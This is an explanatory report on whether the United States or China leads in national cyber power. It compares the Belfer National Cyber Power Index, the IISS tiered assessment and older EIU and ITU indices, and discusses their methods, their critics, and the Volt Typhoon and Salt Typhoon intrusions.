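# Global cyber power rankings and whether the United States or China leads

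## What the rankings say and what they try to measure

Cyber power is a state's ability to use computer networks to achieve national aims. Governments use networks to spy on each other, sabotage equipment, protect their own systems and shape what people read. Several organisations have tried to rank countries by how well they do this, and two of these rankings come up often when people ask whether the United States or China leads. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard's school of government, published its National Cyber Power Index in 2020 and again in 2022. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London defence think tank, published its study in 2021.

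The National Cyber Power Index and the IISS's study both put the United States ahead of China. *National Cyber Power Index 2020* (Voo, Hemani and colleagues, 2020) ranked the United States first and China second among 30 countries. *National Cyber Power Index 2022* (Voo, Hemani and Cassidy, 2022) used a revised set of measurements and had the same top two. The IISS's *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* (2021) sorted 15 countries into three tiers and put only one in the first. The South China Morning Post's *US remains the world's dominant power in cyberspace* reports that this country was the United States, and that China was in the second tier with Australia, Canada, France, Israel, Russia and the United Kingdom.

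| Publisher | Year | Countries | Type of method | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfer Center | 2020 | 30 | Calculated index | 1st | 2nd |
| IISS | 2021 | 15 | Expert judgement | First tier, alone | Second tier |
| Belfer Center | 2022 | 30 | Calculated index | 1st | 2nd |

Below the top two, the Belfer ranking changed a lot between editions. Germany, Canada and Japan dropped out of the top ten, and South Korea, Vietnam and Iran entered it, with Vietnam climbing from 20th to 8th. Voo and colleagues warn that such moves mostly reflect what has become public about each state, and that a country can fall without getting weaker. The top two stayed the same, which is some reason to think their positions are not an accident of one year's data. This is weaker evidence than independent confirmation would be, since the same project produced both editions using the same framework.

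### What states do with computer networks

The activities called "cyber" have little in common except that they involve computers. The most familiar is espionage, in which an intelligence service breaks into another government's computers and copies material such as military plans, personnel records or the messages of senior politicians. A state can also steal designs from foreign companies to help its own industry. The USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a chapter from a commission that advises the US Congress on China, lists this kind of theft among the main points on which the US and Chinese governments disagree about acceptable conduct. China has long denied doing it.

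Sabotage gets more news coverage. Stuxnet, for example, malicious software made by the United States and Israel and discovered in 2010, damaged many of the centrifuges in an Iranian nuclear facility. Defence involves securing government systems and power grids, and teaching ordinary people not to fall for fraudulent emails.

Control of information can mean censorship and propaganda at home or disinformation abroad. Voo and colleagues classify North Korea's attack on Sony Pictures as information control rather than sabotage because it kept people from seeing a film. States also send delegates to the UN talks and technical committees that write the rules for networks. This work involves no hacking but may matter just as much. The USCC describes China using existing institutions to promote rules that give the state more control over the internet, while also building replacements for those institutions.

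There is no obvious way to weigh these aims against each other, such as stealing blueprints against disabling a power station. The Belfer team scored each aim separately before combining the scores, so its 2020 results show how the leader changes with the activity.

| Aim, in the 2020 Belfer index | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance at home | 3rd | 1st |
| Defence | 4th | 1st |
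| Control of information | 1st | 3rd |
| Foreign intelligence | 1st | 3rd |
| Commercial and technological growth | 2nd | 1st |
| Offence (sabotage) | 1st | 4th |
| Norms and technical standards | 1st | 5th |

In the 2020 index, the United States led on four aims and China on three. The overall ranking weighted every aim equally, but if cyber power is mostly about protecting one's own country or growing its industry, the index is evidence that China was ahead.

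These finer rankings are also much less stable than the overall ranking. China came first on defence in 2020 but 21st in 2022, when Australia came first. Chinese defences are unlikely to have weakened that much in two years. The Belfer team had adjusted some of its indicators between editions, and it could only score what was public.

Part of the trouble is that nobody has settled what cyber power is. The Belfer Center's *Cyber Power* (2010), an early paper on the subject by the political scientist Joseph Nye, begins its summary with "power depends upon context". Ten years later, the Belfer Center's *Reconceptualizing Cyber Power*, by the team behind the index, acknowledged that there was still no generally agreed definition. It noted that the World Economic Forum and others had called China, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States "cyber superpowers" without explaining how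 a country qualified.

Ruohonen (2020), in *Do Cyber Capabilities and Cyber Power Incentivize International Cooperation?*, likens cyber power to democracy and the rule of law, because people need to compare countries on all three but no one can define them rigorously enough to make the comparisons reliable. Ruohonen adds that assigning a number to a whole country is often a political act. These problems don't justify giving up on measurement, and Ruohonen agrees, but readers need to interpret each ranking alongside its definition of cyber power.

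### Earlier rankings that put the United Kingdom first

Two older rankings show how much the results depend on the definition of cyber power. The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), the research arm of the Economist's publisher, produced a cyber power index in 2011 with sponsorship from the American consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, compiled a cybersecurity index for 2018. Voo and colleagues listed both alongside their own results in 2020. In both older rankings, the United Kingdom comes first, the United States comes second, and China is not in the top ten.

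The Economist Intelligence Unit's *Cyber Power Index* defined cyber power as the ability to withstand attacks and to deploy the digital infrastructure that a productive, secure economy needs. It scored 19 members of the G20 group of large economies in four categories of roughly equal weight: law and regulation, economic and social conditions, technology infrastructure, and the use of digital technology in industries such as health and transport. The United Kingdom scored 76.8 out of 100 and the United States 75.4. Argentina, which had no cybersecurity plan and did not appear to be writing one, came 12th. China came 13th with 34.6.

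That result makes sense as a measure of how digital and how open a society was in 2011, but it is absurd as a measure of which state can do most to its rivals through a computer network. China ranked 8th on economic and social conditions and second to last on law and regulation, a category in which the Economist Intelligence Unit deducted points for censorship. The 2020 Belfer index counts control of information among the aims that contribute to power, along with domestic surveillance, on which China ranked first. A government that controls what its citizens see online can therefore gain points in the Belfer index for conduct that lost it points in the 2011 index.

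ITU's *Global Cybersecurity Index* (2019) measures member states' "commitment" to cybersecurity, drawing on their self-assessments. Its 25 indicators fall under five headings, which eTrade for all's *How are governments staying safe?* lists as legislation, technical mechanisms, organisational structures, capacity-building and cooperation. When an earlier edition came out, ITU's *UK ranks fifth in global cyber security rankings* cautioned that the index did not measure the success of a country's safeguards or the level of risk it faced. A small, well-organised state can do very well on such an index. Lithuania ranked fourth in the world in 2018 but is third from the bottom in the Belfer chart two years later.

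Neither index counted offence. Voo and colleagues make a point of this, and although they had a rival product to promote, the older indices' own statements of purpose bear them out. (A fourth project in their comparison, the Potomac Institute's Cyber Readiness Index of 2015, examined 125 countries and gave none of them a score or a rank.)

China's second place in the Belfer ranking seems to owe more to surveillance, defence and commerce, where it came first in 2020, than to offence, where it came fourth, one of its weaker results. The defence result is hard to square with the ITU's index, which was also trying to measure domestic security. The two indices covered roughly the same subject two years apart, yet Belfer put China first and the ITU left it outside the top ten. Some of the gap between the 2011 and 2020 results must be real, since China's digital economy grew enormously in those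 nine years. But growth can't explain much of the two-year gap between the ITU and Belfer results, most of which has to come from the choice of what to measure and which countries to compare.

### A calculated score and an argued judgement

The Belfer and IISS results rest on different kinds of reasoning. The Belfer index is a composite index, a single score that combines many measurements. It puts figures such as the number of patents a country files and the share of its people who are online on a common scale, and weights each country's capabilities by the evidence that it intends to use them.

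This approach lets outsiders examine what lies behind the result. Ruohonen did so within weeks of publication, setting aside the headline score as too crude and working with the individual variables. The weakness is that someone has to decide what every figure means. A population that is mostly online is easier for its government to monitor and also easier for foreigners to attack, so Voo and colleagues count the same percentage in a country's favour for surveillance and against it for defence. That choice is reasonable, but the final score reflects many like it. The index also includes some expert opinion. For North Korea, the team could not find reliable measurements for many of the capabilities, so it asked several specialists for their views.

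The IISS study is a net assessment, a structured comparison in which experts weigh rivals' strengths and weaknesses in prose rather than by calculation. The work began in February 2019, according to Breaking Defense (2021), and examined each state under seven headings, from strategy to offensive capability. IISS's *Cyber capabilities and national power* (2021) presents this method as broader than that of existing indices. States with world-leading strengths under every heading go in the first tier, and those with such strengths under some headings go in the second. The third tier is for states with actual or potential strengths but also significant weaknesses.

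The chapter on the United Kingdom shows how the IISS reaches its judgements. To assess Britain's signals-intelligence agency, GCHQ, the IISS cites the agency's record of detecting and disrupting hostile activity, reports by parliamentary committees, and hints in the documents that the American contractor Edward Snowden leaked. It infers from the leaks that Britain still has a world-leading ability in cryptography, the making and breaking of codes. It then weighs these strengths against Britain's weaknesses: too few skilled people, less money than the United States or China can spend, and dependence on foreign equipment. Readers can follow each step and disagree with it, but there is no calculation to rerun, and a different group of experts might have drawn the lines between tiers elsewhere.

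An index ranks one country first and another second even when the gap is as small as the 1.4 points between Britain and the United States in 2011. Tiers avoid that false precision but hide differences within each group, so the IISS tiers alone do not show whether China ranks above Britain or Canada.

Agreement between the two methods therefore carries some weight, but they are not fully independent. The IISS judges actual strength, yet it cites Britain's first place in the ITU's index of stated commitment as evidence that the country's security arrangements work. The ITU had said of an earlier edition that the index did not measure success.

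### Public evidence about a secret activity

Both projects depend on public information about something states mostly hide. The IISS used government documents, other open sources and interviews with experts. The Belfer team used public data and sought expert opinions where data was lacking. Analysts of conventional forces can count tanks and soldiers, but few governments publish the size of their hacking units, and the best operations may stay hidden for years or permanently. IISS's *Military cyber capabilities* explains that the scarcity of information led the institute to concentrate on a few select indicators in a narrower project on armed forces.

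Secrecy affects some countries' rankings more than others. Voo and colleagues observe that Western democracies have begun to disclose more about their military cyber capabilities, sometimes to deter adversaries. They suspect China, Israel, Iran and North Korea in particular of concealing theirs, and they accept that a deliberately secretive state will rank too low. This bias favours the United States over China. There is also a bias in the other direction, because states get credit in the index for attacks that someone has discovered and publicly blamed on them, so a country whose hackers avoid detection scores lower. Nobody working from open sources can say which bias is larger.

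Espionage is the hardest part to score, even when it is discovered. According to a Carnegie Endowment analysis (2021), what matters is the value of the intelligence, not the volume of data taken. Many Chinese operations seem to collect information, or secure access to systems, that may only become useful later. Anyone compiling a ranking would have to estimate the value of stolen files before anyone, possibly including the people who stole them, knows how useful they are.

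## The Belfer index: a calculated score

Voo and colleagues used 27 indicators of a state's capability and 32 of its intent for the 2020 edition of the index. The 2022 edition has 29 capability indicators. Both editions group the indicators by objective, such as defence or foreign intelligence, with seven objectives in 2020 and eight in 2022.

### From raw figures to a score

Most of the capability indicators are ordinary statistics, such as the number of the world's top 100 technology firms based in the country or the share of computers infected with malware. Others are grades the team assigned. For example, a state with no military cyber command gets 0, and one whose command is more than five years old gets 4.

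These figures come in different units, so the team put each one on a scale from 0 to 1 by a method called min-max:

rescaled value = (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

Suppose internet use ranged from 40% in the least connected country to 90% in the most connected. A country at 80% would score 0.8. The team reversed the scale for measures where a high figure is bad, such as malware infections.

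The average of a state's rescaled indicators for an objective is its capability score. The team multiplied this by the state's intent score for the same objective, and added up the results:

cyber power = sum over all objectives of (capability score × intent score)

The index multiplies a state's capability score by its intent score because a government may not want to use everything it has. A state that scores 60 out of 100 for capability in sabotage and 0.5 for intent gets 30 points. Voo and colleagues point out that the US government could control a lot of online speech by passing laws for the social media companies based in the United States, but that the First Amendment makes it unlikely to try.

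To score intent, the researchers read national strategies, military documents and officials' public statements. They asked mostly yes-or-no questions, such as whether the military's cyber unit acknowledges having a destructive capability. They also gave credit for strategies that were detailed, long-standing and recently updated. In 2020 this material made up half the intent score. The other half came from attributed attacks, those that someone has publicly blamed on a state. (Defence and norms had no attack question in 2020.)

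A known weakness of min-max, which the Belfer report acknowledges, is that extreme values strongly influence the result. If one country had 50 of the top 100 technology firms, the next had 10 and the lowest had none, the runner-up would score only 0.2. This probably helps the United States on indicators that count large companies.

### Where the American lead comes from

China had the highest average intent score in 2020, at 80.3 out of 100 against 76.7 for the United States. The United States still came first overall, so its lead came from capability. Using these averages alone, China would have matched the US overall score with about 96% of US capability (76.7 ÷ 80.3). The United States ranked first in capability on five of the seven objectives, and China on one, defence.

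The 96% figure is only a rough guide, because the index multiplies capability by intent for each objective separately and then adds the results. For example, a state might have capability scores of 80 and 20 on two objectives, and intent scores of 1 and 0.5. It gets 90 points if the higher intent score goes with the higher capability score, but only 60 if it goes with the lower one, even though the averages are the same.

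China ranked first on three objectives in 2020, but it owed only one of those places, defence, to a higher capability score. On commerce, the United States ranked first for capability and China third, but China ranked first for intent and the United States ninth. Half of the intent score depended on attributed attacks, and the team found that only China, Iran and North Korea had been caught stealing from foreign industry. Surveillance followed the same pattern, with the United States first for capability and China fourth.

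This may explain why people described the same result so differently. CyberScoop's *Chinese cyber power is neck-and-neck with US, Harvard research finds* quotes Eric Rosenbach, co-director of the Belfer Center, saying that China was "almost at a peer level with the U.S." The Belfer report describes a significant gap in capability in most areas. Both can be right, since China's higher intent narrows the gap in the combined score.

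In 2022 the United States was ahead of China on five objectives and behind on three. China again had the highest average intent score, with the United States second.

| Objective, in the 2022 Belfer index | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intelligence | 1st | 2nd |
| Defence | 3rd | 21st |
| Control of information | 1st | 3rd |
| Destructive operations | 1st | 3rd |
| Norms and technical standards | 1st | 4th |
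| Surveillance at home | 4th | 1st |
| Commercial and technological growth | 2nd | 1st |
| Financial gain | No score | 2nd |

### Credit for getting caught

A cyberattack attributed to a state can raise that state's score in two ways. In the 2020 index, a single attack earned full marks on half of the intent score for the objective it served. The number of attacks was also a capability indicator for five of the seven objectives.

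Voo and colleagues reasoned that, because cyber operations are secret, one known operation probably means there were others. They also considered official documents a poor guide on their own, since a government can deny what it does, as China denies stealing American intellectual property. They used a yes-or-no answer for intent and a count for capability so that the two measures would differ. They concede that they cannot account for unattributed attacks, and that the attack data partly explains why China came first on intent.

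This defence works better for intent than for capability. One proven theft is good evidence that a government is willing to steal, but the number of discovered operations depends on how careful the hackers are and who is looking. DeSombre (2022), a co-author of the 2020 index, argues in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* that China no longer minds being named. The testimony describes Chinese hackers altering malware that anyone can find online and reusing tools that the security industry has linked to the Chinese military since 2013. American operators, by this account, put more effort into staying hidden. If that is right, counting attributed attacks overstates China's capability relative to that of the United States.

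The count also gives the same weight to crude and sophisticated attacks. Experts criticized this after the 2020 edition, and Voo and colleagues accepted that it was a weakness. They replied that technical complexity can't be measured from public data, and that it would be a poor guide to ability anyway because different goals need different levels of it. DeSombre calls the focus on sophistication a fallacy, since what matters is whether an operation achieves its goal. That seems correct to me in principle, but the Belfer index counts operations without measuring their success either.

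The 2020 edition relied on a tracker kept by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank. In 2022 the team added a list of significant incidents from another think tank, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The list covers attacks on government agencies, defence companies and high-tech companies, and economic crimes with losses above a million dollars. These criteria favour attacks that matter, but according to Voo and colleagues, the CFR tracker draws on the CSIS list, so some attacks presumably count twice.

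### Censorship and theft as strengths

States get credit for censorship partly through freedom scores published by Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors civil liberties. The team inverted these scores, so that less freedom means more capability in surveillance and information control. Successful requests to Google to remove content also count in a state's favour. Rosenbach writes in the preface to the 2022 edition that the index involves no value judgements about how states use their power. This is consistent with defining power as the ability to achieve national aims, whatever they are.

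Theft of money became the eighth objective in 2022. The team had wanted to include it in 2020 but lacked usable data, and in 2022 it still used only one indicator, the number of known attacks carried out for financial gain. Only North Korea, China, Vietnam and Iran scored above zero. Russia was among the 26 countries that scored zero because the team did not count criminal gangs with close ties to the state. Voo and colleagues call Russia's absence an anomaly and the measure imperfect. All eight objectives had equal weight, and this one added to China's total but not to that of the United States, so the American lead on the other seven was larger than its overall lead.

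### Secret programmes and missing figures

The Belfer index says that some states, including China and Israel, may be hiding capabilities. Israel seems to be the most clearly underrated of them. It came 11th in 2020 and 19th in 2022, and in 2020 it ranked below Spain on offence, despite its part in Stuxnet. The index acknowledges that this is out of line with expert opinion and attributes it mainly to secrecy, but adds that Israel lacks the economic weight of the leading states.

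In *Ranking National Cyber Power*, the security writer Schneier (2020) welcomed the index as the start of a conversation but insisted that people should argue about its criteria and methods. When readers complained about Israel's position, Schneier asked them to name the specific errors that had caused it. Their replies were mostly about secrecy and reputation. Schneier's request was fair, but an index without errors can still miss whatever its sources don't cover.

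Gaps in the data matter less for the United States and China than for countries such as Vietnam, which came eighth in 2022 with several estimated figures. The team kept an indicator if it had figures for at least 21 of the 30 countries, and estimated the missing ones. In 2020 it used Australia's malware infection rates for New Zealand, and assumed that North Korea had no infections because so few people there are online. In 2022 it estimated the number of military cyber staff for nine countries. The United States needed no estimates in either year. China needed none in 2020 and one in 2022, for the size of its national standards body.

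### Rankings that move with the indicators

China's fall on defence between the two editions was even steeper for capability alone, and other capability rankings also moved a long way.

| Capability ranking | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| China, defence | 1st | 29th |
| United States, defence | 7th | 1st |
| Singapore, defence | 2nd | 18th |
| China, surveillance | 4th | 1st |
| United States, surveillance | 1st | 19th |

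In 2022, the index ranked China's defence capability below North Korea's, which was 20th. A country with few connected computers has less to attack, but hardly anyone would take these results as a ranking of defensive skill.

The most likely cause is the change in indicators. In 2020 the team counted fast broadband, fast mobile internet and a good supply of skilled workers towards defence, reasoning that fast networks tend to be modern and therefore better protected. The 2022 list drops all three and adds an index of how well people understand cyber risk. Singapore had the fastest broadband in the world in 2020, so its fall fits this explanation. For surveillance, the team replaced a 2016 count of companies selling the technology with a count of those attending certain arms fairs. Neither edition lists every country's value on every indicator, so readers cannot work out how much each change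 contributed.

Rosenbach warns in the preface that the 2022 edition is a snapshot and not "a linear step from the 2020 index". The warning is justified, but the report also prints the 2020 and 2022 top tens side by side and discusses which countries rose and fell.

Voo and colleagues tested the 2020 calculation by giving every capability equal weight and found no substantial change in the ranking. They also tried a different way of rescaling the indicators but did not report how closely the results matched. Neither test involved replacing the indicators. The 2022 edition was in effect an unintended test of that kind, and the United States and China kept their overall positions, although their rankings on defence and surveillance changed.

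### A co-author's objections

In the 2022 testimony, DeSombre called indices comparing Chinese and American cyber power "a Red Herring" and told the commission that China was a major peer. DeSombre's main example of a badly chosen measurement came from the IISS study, but the testimony also included the objection that anyone who scores public documents may mistake China's silence about its offensive capabilities for weakness. That objection applies directly to the Belfer index.

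In the 2020 results for offence, for example, China ranked third on capability and the United Kingdom fifth. But the United Kingdom ranked first on intent, partly because of its openness, while China ranked seventh because Beijing officially opposes all cyber attacks. In the combined ranking, the United Kingdom was second and China fourth. The 2020 index also counted published military doctrine as a capability. The 2022 index dropped that indicator, but official acknowledgements still counted towards intent.

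DeSombre also describes a Chinese strength in finding unknown flaws in other people's software, which no Belfer indicator measures. At the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest, competitors demonstrated 30 successful attacks on American products in 2021, 40% more than at a comparable international event. The Chinese government learns of the flaws before the companies do. The testimony was partly a case for more spending on American defences, but it also lists US advantages, including ownership of much of the world's fibre-optic cable and a global network of intelligence partners. The Belfer index does not measure these either, so its omissions do not all disadvantage China.

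## The IISS assessment: expert judgement in three tiers

The IISS spent two years on its study and wrote a chapter on each of the 15 countries. Every chapter judges its country in the same seven categories:

- national strategy and military doctrine
- government organisation and the chain of command
- ability to gather intelligence through computer networks
- benefits from digital technology, and dependence on foreigners for it
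- protection of networks and recovery from attacks
- leadership in international cyber affairs
- ability to attack

The IISS uses these judgements to assign tiers, and only a country with world-leading strengths in every category reaches the first. It doesn't combine the judgements into a total, so strength in one category can't make up for weakness in another. A country that led the world in six categories and did badly in the seventh would be in the second tier, alongside a country that led in only two. China's tier therefore shows that it lacks world-leading strengths in at least one category, but not how far behind it is.

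### Why the United States came first

Greg Austin, a senior fellow at the IISS who worked on the study, told the South China Morning Post that the digital economy was the main reason for the American lead. As evidence, HSToday's *U.S. Ranks as Most Cyber-Capable Nation With China Close Behind* reports that the 2020 Fortune Global 500, a list of the world's largest companies by revenue, included 51 technology and telecoms companies, and that the United States and its allies dominated 43 of them. Austin had made the same argument in an interview republished by Strategic Study India (2020), using the previous year's list, in which the United States had 14 such companies, China had eight and Taiwan had seven.

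Revenue is a questionable measure of cyber power, since a company can sell a lot of phones without helping its government hack other countries. Companies contribute more clearly when they supply a rival's core technology or investigate attacks. The IISS noted that China still relied on American companies such as Microsoft, Oracle and Qualcomm, and that private American companies could detect attacks and work out which state was responsible.

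Intelligence was another US strength. Austin explained in the 2020 interview that an attack on a particular system requires current knowledge of its software. A state that studied Iran's nuclear centrifuges in 2006 and came back with a cyber weapon in 2009 might find that the Iranians had changed the configuration. The attacker has to keep checking, almost daily, and Austin thought the United States and its allies could do this far better than any single country. The closest US partners are the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. China has no similar alliance, and Austin saw no sign that it wanted to build one with Russia.

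The public evidence is thinnest on offence. Breaking Defense's *US ‘Retains Clear Superiority’ In Cyber; China Rising* (2021) reports that the IISS thought the United States probably had the world's most advanced offensive capability, but that much of it was still "largely undemonstrated". Stuxnet and the Snowden documents are both evidence of great American skill, so an opinion piece in The Washington Times (2021) went too far when it called the IISS's judgement speculation because nobody could know what the United States can do without spying on it. But the IISS was comparing countries, and there is even less public evidence about the best weapons China has never used.

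### Why China was in the second tier

According to the USCC, the IISS judged that China had probably developed effective offensive cyber tools for use in combat, partly because Chinese hackers had so often stolen sensitive information from American networks. China was weaker at defence and at analysing the information it stole.

Free Malaysia Today's *China’s cyber power at least 10 years behind the US* (2021) reports the reasoning on both points. The IISS suggested that China's focus on "content security", which means keeping politically subversive material off its domestic internet, may have distracted it from protecting the networks themselves. It considered Chinese intelligence analysis less mature than that of the Five Eyes because it was driven by ideology and increasingly tied to the political goals of Communist Party leaders. The second point is plausible, since stolen files are of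 limited use if analysts are afraid to report what they mean, but it is very hard to check from outside.

The evidence that China is weak in defence is better, and some of it comes from China. The USCC puts its shortage of skilled cybersecurity workers at about 1.4 million, and cites a Chinese official who said in 2018 that only around 8,000 people graduated in the subject each year. Chinese companies made up less than 7% of the world's cybersecurity industry in 2019.

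The IISS does not seem to have applied the same standard to every country. It cited China's shortage of professionals and reliance on American companies for core internet technology as evidence that the country's core defences were weak. Britain has both weaknesses too, and the IISS found that its networks rely on foreign supply chains more than Chinese ones do. Yet it described Britain's cybersecurity system as world-class. The difference may be justified because Britain buys much of its equipment from friendly countries, while China depends on its main rival, and because Britain has a national cybersecurity centre that the IISS rates highly. But the tier rule does not specify how large a shortage must be before it counts against a country.

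Robert Hannigan, a former head of GCHQ, agreed with many of the study's conclusions but doubted that weak defences would hold China and Russia back much. According to Free Malaysia Today, he argued that they need good security less urgently than open Western economies, which are under constant attack from criminal gangs that Russia tolerates. This explains why Russia can manage with poor defences in peacetime. The argument applies less clearly to China, and much less to a war in which the United States would be trying to break into Chinese military systems.

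Austin restated the case with such a war in mind at a 2023 webinar, transcribed in the Australia-China Relations Institute's *Cyber impacts on the US/PRC military balance* (2023). He said military analysts used to compare ships with ships, when they should have compared one side's ships with the other side's anti-ship weapons. By the same logic, analysts should compare one country's cyber offence with its rival's cyber defence. Austin concluded that the United States had clear superiority, largely because China's defences were very weak.

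Comparing American offence with Chinese defence is a better test than comparing the two countries' hackers. But Chinese offence against American defence matters just as much, and Austin's argument is less useful there. Caitríona Heinl, an Irish security specialist on the same panel, pointed out that a war would put civilian infrastructure at risk as well as military targets, and that American infrastructure may be highly vulnerable.

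### A lead of at least ten years

The IISS expected the United States to stay ahead of China for at least ten years from 2021. News reports turned this into different claims. The headline in Free Malaysia Today put China at least ten years behind. Asia Fund Managers reported that China was on pace to catch up in about ten years, and Breaking Defense reported that it would become a highly capable peer competitor over the next decade. The forecast gives only a minimum for how long the lead will last. It doesn't give the size of the gap, since China could be two years behind and stay there, or a date for China to catch up.

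The IISS based its forecast mainly on the "likely durability of US digital-industrial superiority", but also on America's allies. According to HSToday, it also expected the balance to depend on how far the United States restricted China's access to Western technology and how China responded.

China was best placed to join the first tier because its digital industry was large and growing. The other candidates lacked its scale. The IISS doubted that Russia's economy could support its ambitions and noted that the United Kingdom could not afford to invest as much as China. To catch up with the United States, China would need a comparable cyber industry, with closer cooperation between universities, companies and the state, and "radically" better education in the relevant subjects. It would then face a diplomatic problem, the South China Morning Post reports, because it would need to work in alliance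 with other capable states to use its power globally.

Austin was more pessimistic about China in the 2020 interview, expecting it to still be struggling somewhere between the United States and countries like Russia in ten or twenty years, partly because he predicted "political reversals" that would undermine its technology drive. The published forecast is better supported, since industrial leads are easier to observe than future political crises. A little over half of the ten years has now passed, so the forecast cannot yet be judged right or wrong.

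### Critics of the snapshot and the tiers

In *The West Should Not Be Complacent About China's Cyber Capabilities*, Carnegie Endowment scholar Beecroft (2021) compares rankings like this one to the measurements of two boxers before a fight, which describe the fighters but don't show who will win. Beecroft argues that even this comparison overstates what rankings can show, because in cyberspace each boxer is also trying to design the ring. China wants to control information, both to protect Communist Party rule and to modernise its economy, and it prefers to avoid direct confrontation. A ranking of current capabilities will not reflect this strategy, or the value of what China steals, much of which may only become useful years later.

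The IISS accepts part of the criticism. *The impact of cyber ops in the war against Ukraine*, in Asia Pacific Defence Reporter, quotes it as saying that the assessments are only "a snapshot in time". Still, the IISS tried to look further ahead in its ten-year forecast, which considered the industrial trends that China's strategy depends on.

Beecroft's criticism about the control of information is more convincing. None of the seven categories is devoted to it, although the IISS called China's system of surveillance and censorship the most extensive in the world. The omission fits the institute's definition of cyber power, which *Redefining state influence in cyberspace* (Naicker, 2024) reports as the ability to project power in cyberspace, achieve strategic objectives and exert influence globally. Controlling one's own citizens is not obviously a form of global influence. Including information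 control would probably not have put China first, since China came second in the Belfer index, which scores surveillance and information control as two of its eight objectives.

Beecroft is right that a state can have excellent cyber tools and use them badly. The IISS put the United States alone at the top, but according to HSToday it also found that Russia and China had used their tools more effectively than the United States and its allies, whose tools were the most sophisticated. If cyber power means achieving national aims, effective use should count for at least as much as sophistication. But nobody has a good way to measure effective use, and Beecroft expects the effects of Chinese cyber power to emerge only over a decade or more. The difference between capability and effect is therefore a reason to doubt the American lead, but it is not evidence that China leads.

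The intelligence analyst Emilio Iasiello objects to tiers altogether in OODA Loop's *Don’t Rely on Tiered Rankings to Measure Cyber Power*. He complains that the study does not state its assumptions at the start, such as which public accusations of hacking were treated as true. He also argues that a published strategy doesn't make a country safer, although strategy is one of the study's seven categories. And he says that if American dominance were as great as the study suggests, other governments ought to fear it, yet they and various criminals attack American targets all the time.

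The complaint about assumptions is fair, and the problem would have been easy to fix. The point about constant attacks is weaker, because a country can be powerful and vulnerable at once, and a rich country with many computers will always attract thieves. Iasiello proposes judging states by the damage their known attacks have done. That would bring back the main problem with the Belfer index's attack counts, because it would reward states for getting caught. Iasiello admits that known attacks may not reflect a state's full capability.

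### Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon

The USCC chapter of 2022 was an early challenge to the IISS's placement of China in the second tier. It describes a "robust debate" over whether China was already a peer of the United States, and reports that Chinese hackers exploited more previously unknown software flaws between 2012 and 2021 than hackers from any other country. In 2021, one Chinese group broke into Microsoft's email server software and left openings that exposed at least 30,000 organisations in the United States.

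The chapter also says that the Chinese military may have 60,000 cyber personnel, ten times as many as US Cyber Command's main force. In the 2023 webinar, Austin put the total US military cyber effort at 238,000 people, including civilians and contractors. The two American figures differ by a factor of about 40 because they count different people, so neither makes a sound comparison with China's 60,000. The IISS's database, which the USCC cites, classed 18.2% of the units in China's cyber force as offensive, against 2.8% of those under US Cyber Command, which suggests a difference in emphasis.

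More serious evidence came in February 2024, when American security agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, had broken into communications, energy, transport and water organisations in the United States. The hackers had kept access to some of these networks for at least five years. They were hard to notice because they relied heavily on tools already on the victims' computers. The agencies concluded that the hackers were preparing to disrupt infrastructure in a crisis or war, because the choice of targets did not fit ordinary espionage.

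Salt Typhoon, another Chinese group, targeted telecoms companies. The FBI and the US cybersecurity agency said in November 2024 that hackers linked to China had stolen customers' call records from several companies and intercepted the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information about surveillance requests that American law enforcement had made under court orders. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies armed conflict, describes further espionage campaigns in 2025 that states may have used to prepare for future conflicts.

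If some of the Volt Typhoon intrusions were at least five years old in February 2024, they had begun by about the time the IISS started its research. The IISS could hardly have scored an operation that the victims had not found. Still, its 2021 report was broadly right that China was positioning capabilities "for disruptive effect in case of future conflict".

These intrusions do not show that China belonged in the first tier, because they provide no evidence about Chinese defences, the main reason for its place. The United States may also have equally good but undisclosed access to Chinese networks. The intrusions cast more doubt on the American result. A first-tier country must be world-leading in security and resilience, which is hard to reconcile with foreign hackers remaining in its infrastructure for five years. The Washington Times piece had already called defence America's "Achilles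 Heel" in 2021. If applied strictly, the IISS's rule might leave the first tier empty. The United States could still be the strongest country overall, but the tiers would no longer show it.

### Where the two rankings disagree

The IISS and Belfer results are fairly similar near the top. Six of the eight countries in the first two IISS tiers were in the Belfer top ten in 2022.

| Country | IISS tier, 2021 | Belfer rank, 2022 |
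|---|---|---|
| United States | First | 1st |
| China | Second | 2nd |
| Russia | Second | 3rd |
| United Kingdom | Second | 4th |
| Australia | Second | 5th |
| France | Second | 9th |
| Canada | Second | Outside the top ten |
| Israel | Second | 19th |
| Vietnam | Third | 8th |
| Iran | Third | 10th |
| Japan | Third | Outside the top ten |

Israel is the clearest example of a country that does better under expert judgement than in an index. The IISS credited it with a vibrant cyber industry, a well-prepared private sector and significant offensive capability. Experts can consider Stuxnet and what other specialists say about Israeli hackers, while the Belfer index relies on published figures. The IISS result is more believable here. But experts may also be repeating a reputation, and if a country is secretive, they can't tell whether it deserves a good one.

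Vietnam, by contrast, ranks eighth in the index by Voo and colleagues, but the IISS placed it among states at an early stage of developing cyber power. The index weights every objective equally, so a country can climb it by being active in many areas without being outstanding in any. Vietnam's rank reflects the breadth of its known activity more than what it could do to a well-defended opponent.

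Iran falls between these cases. The IISS found that it lacked the resources, talent and infrastructure for sophisticated operations but had used simpler techniques widely and with some success. Austin had called Iran and North Korea "bit-players" in 2020 because their destructive attacks were rare. Iasiello was surprised to see Iran in the third tier, given how active it was. Whether Iran ranks above or below Israel thus depends partly on whether cyber power means the most a state could do or what it regularly does.

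### The 2023 volume and the Cyber Power Matrix

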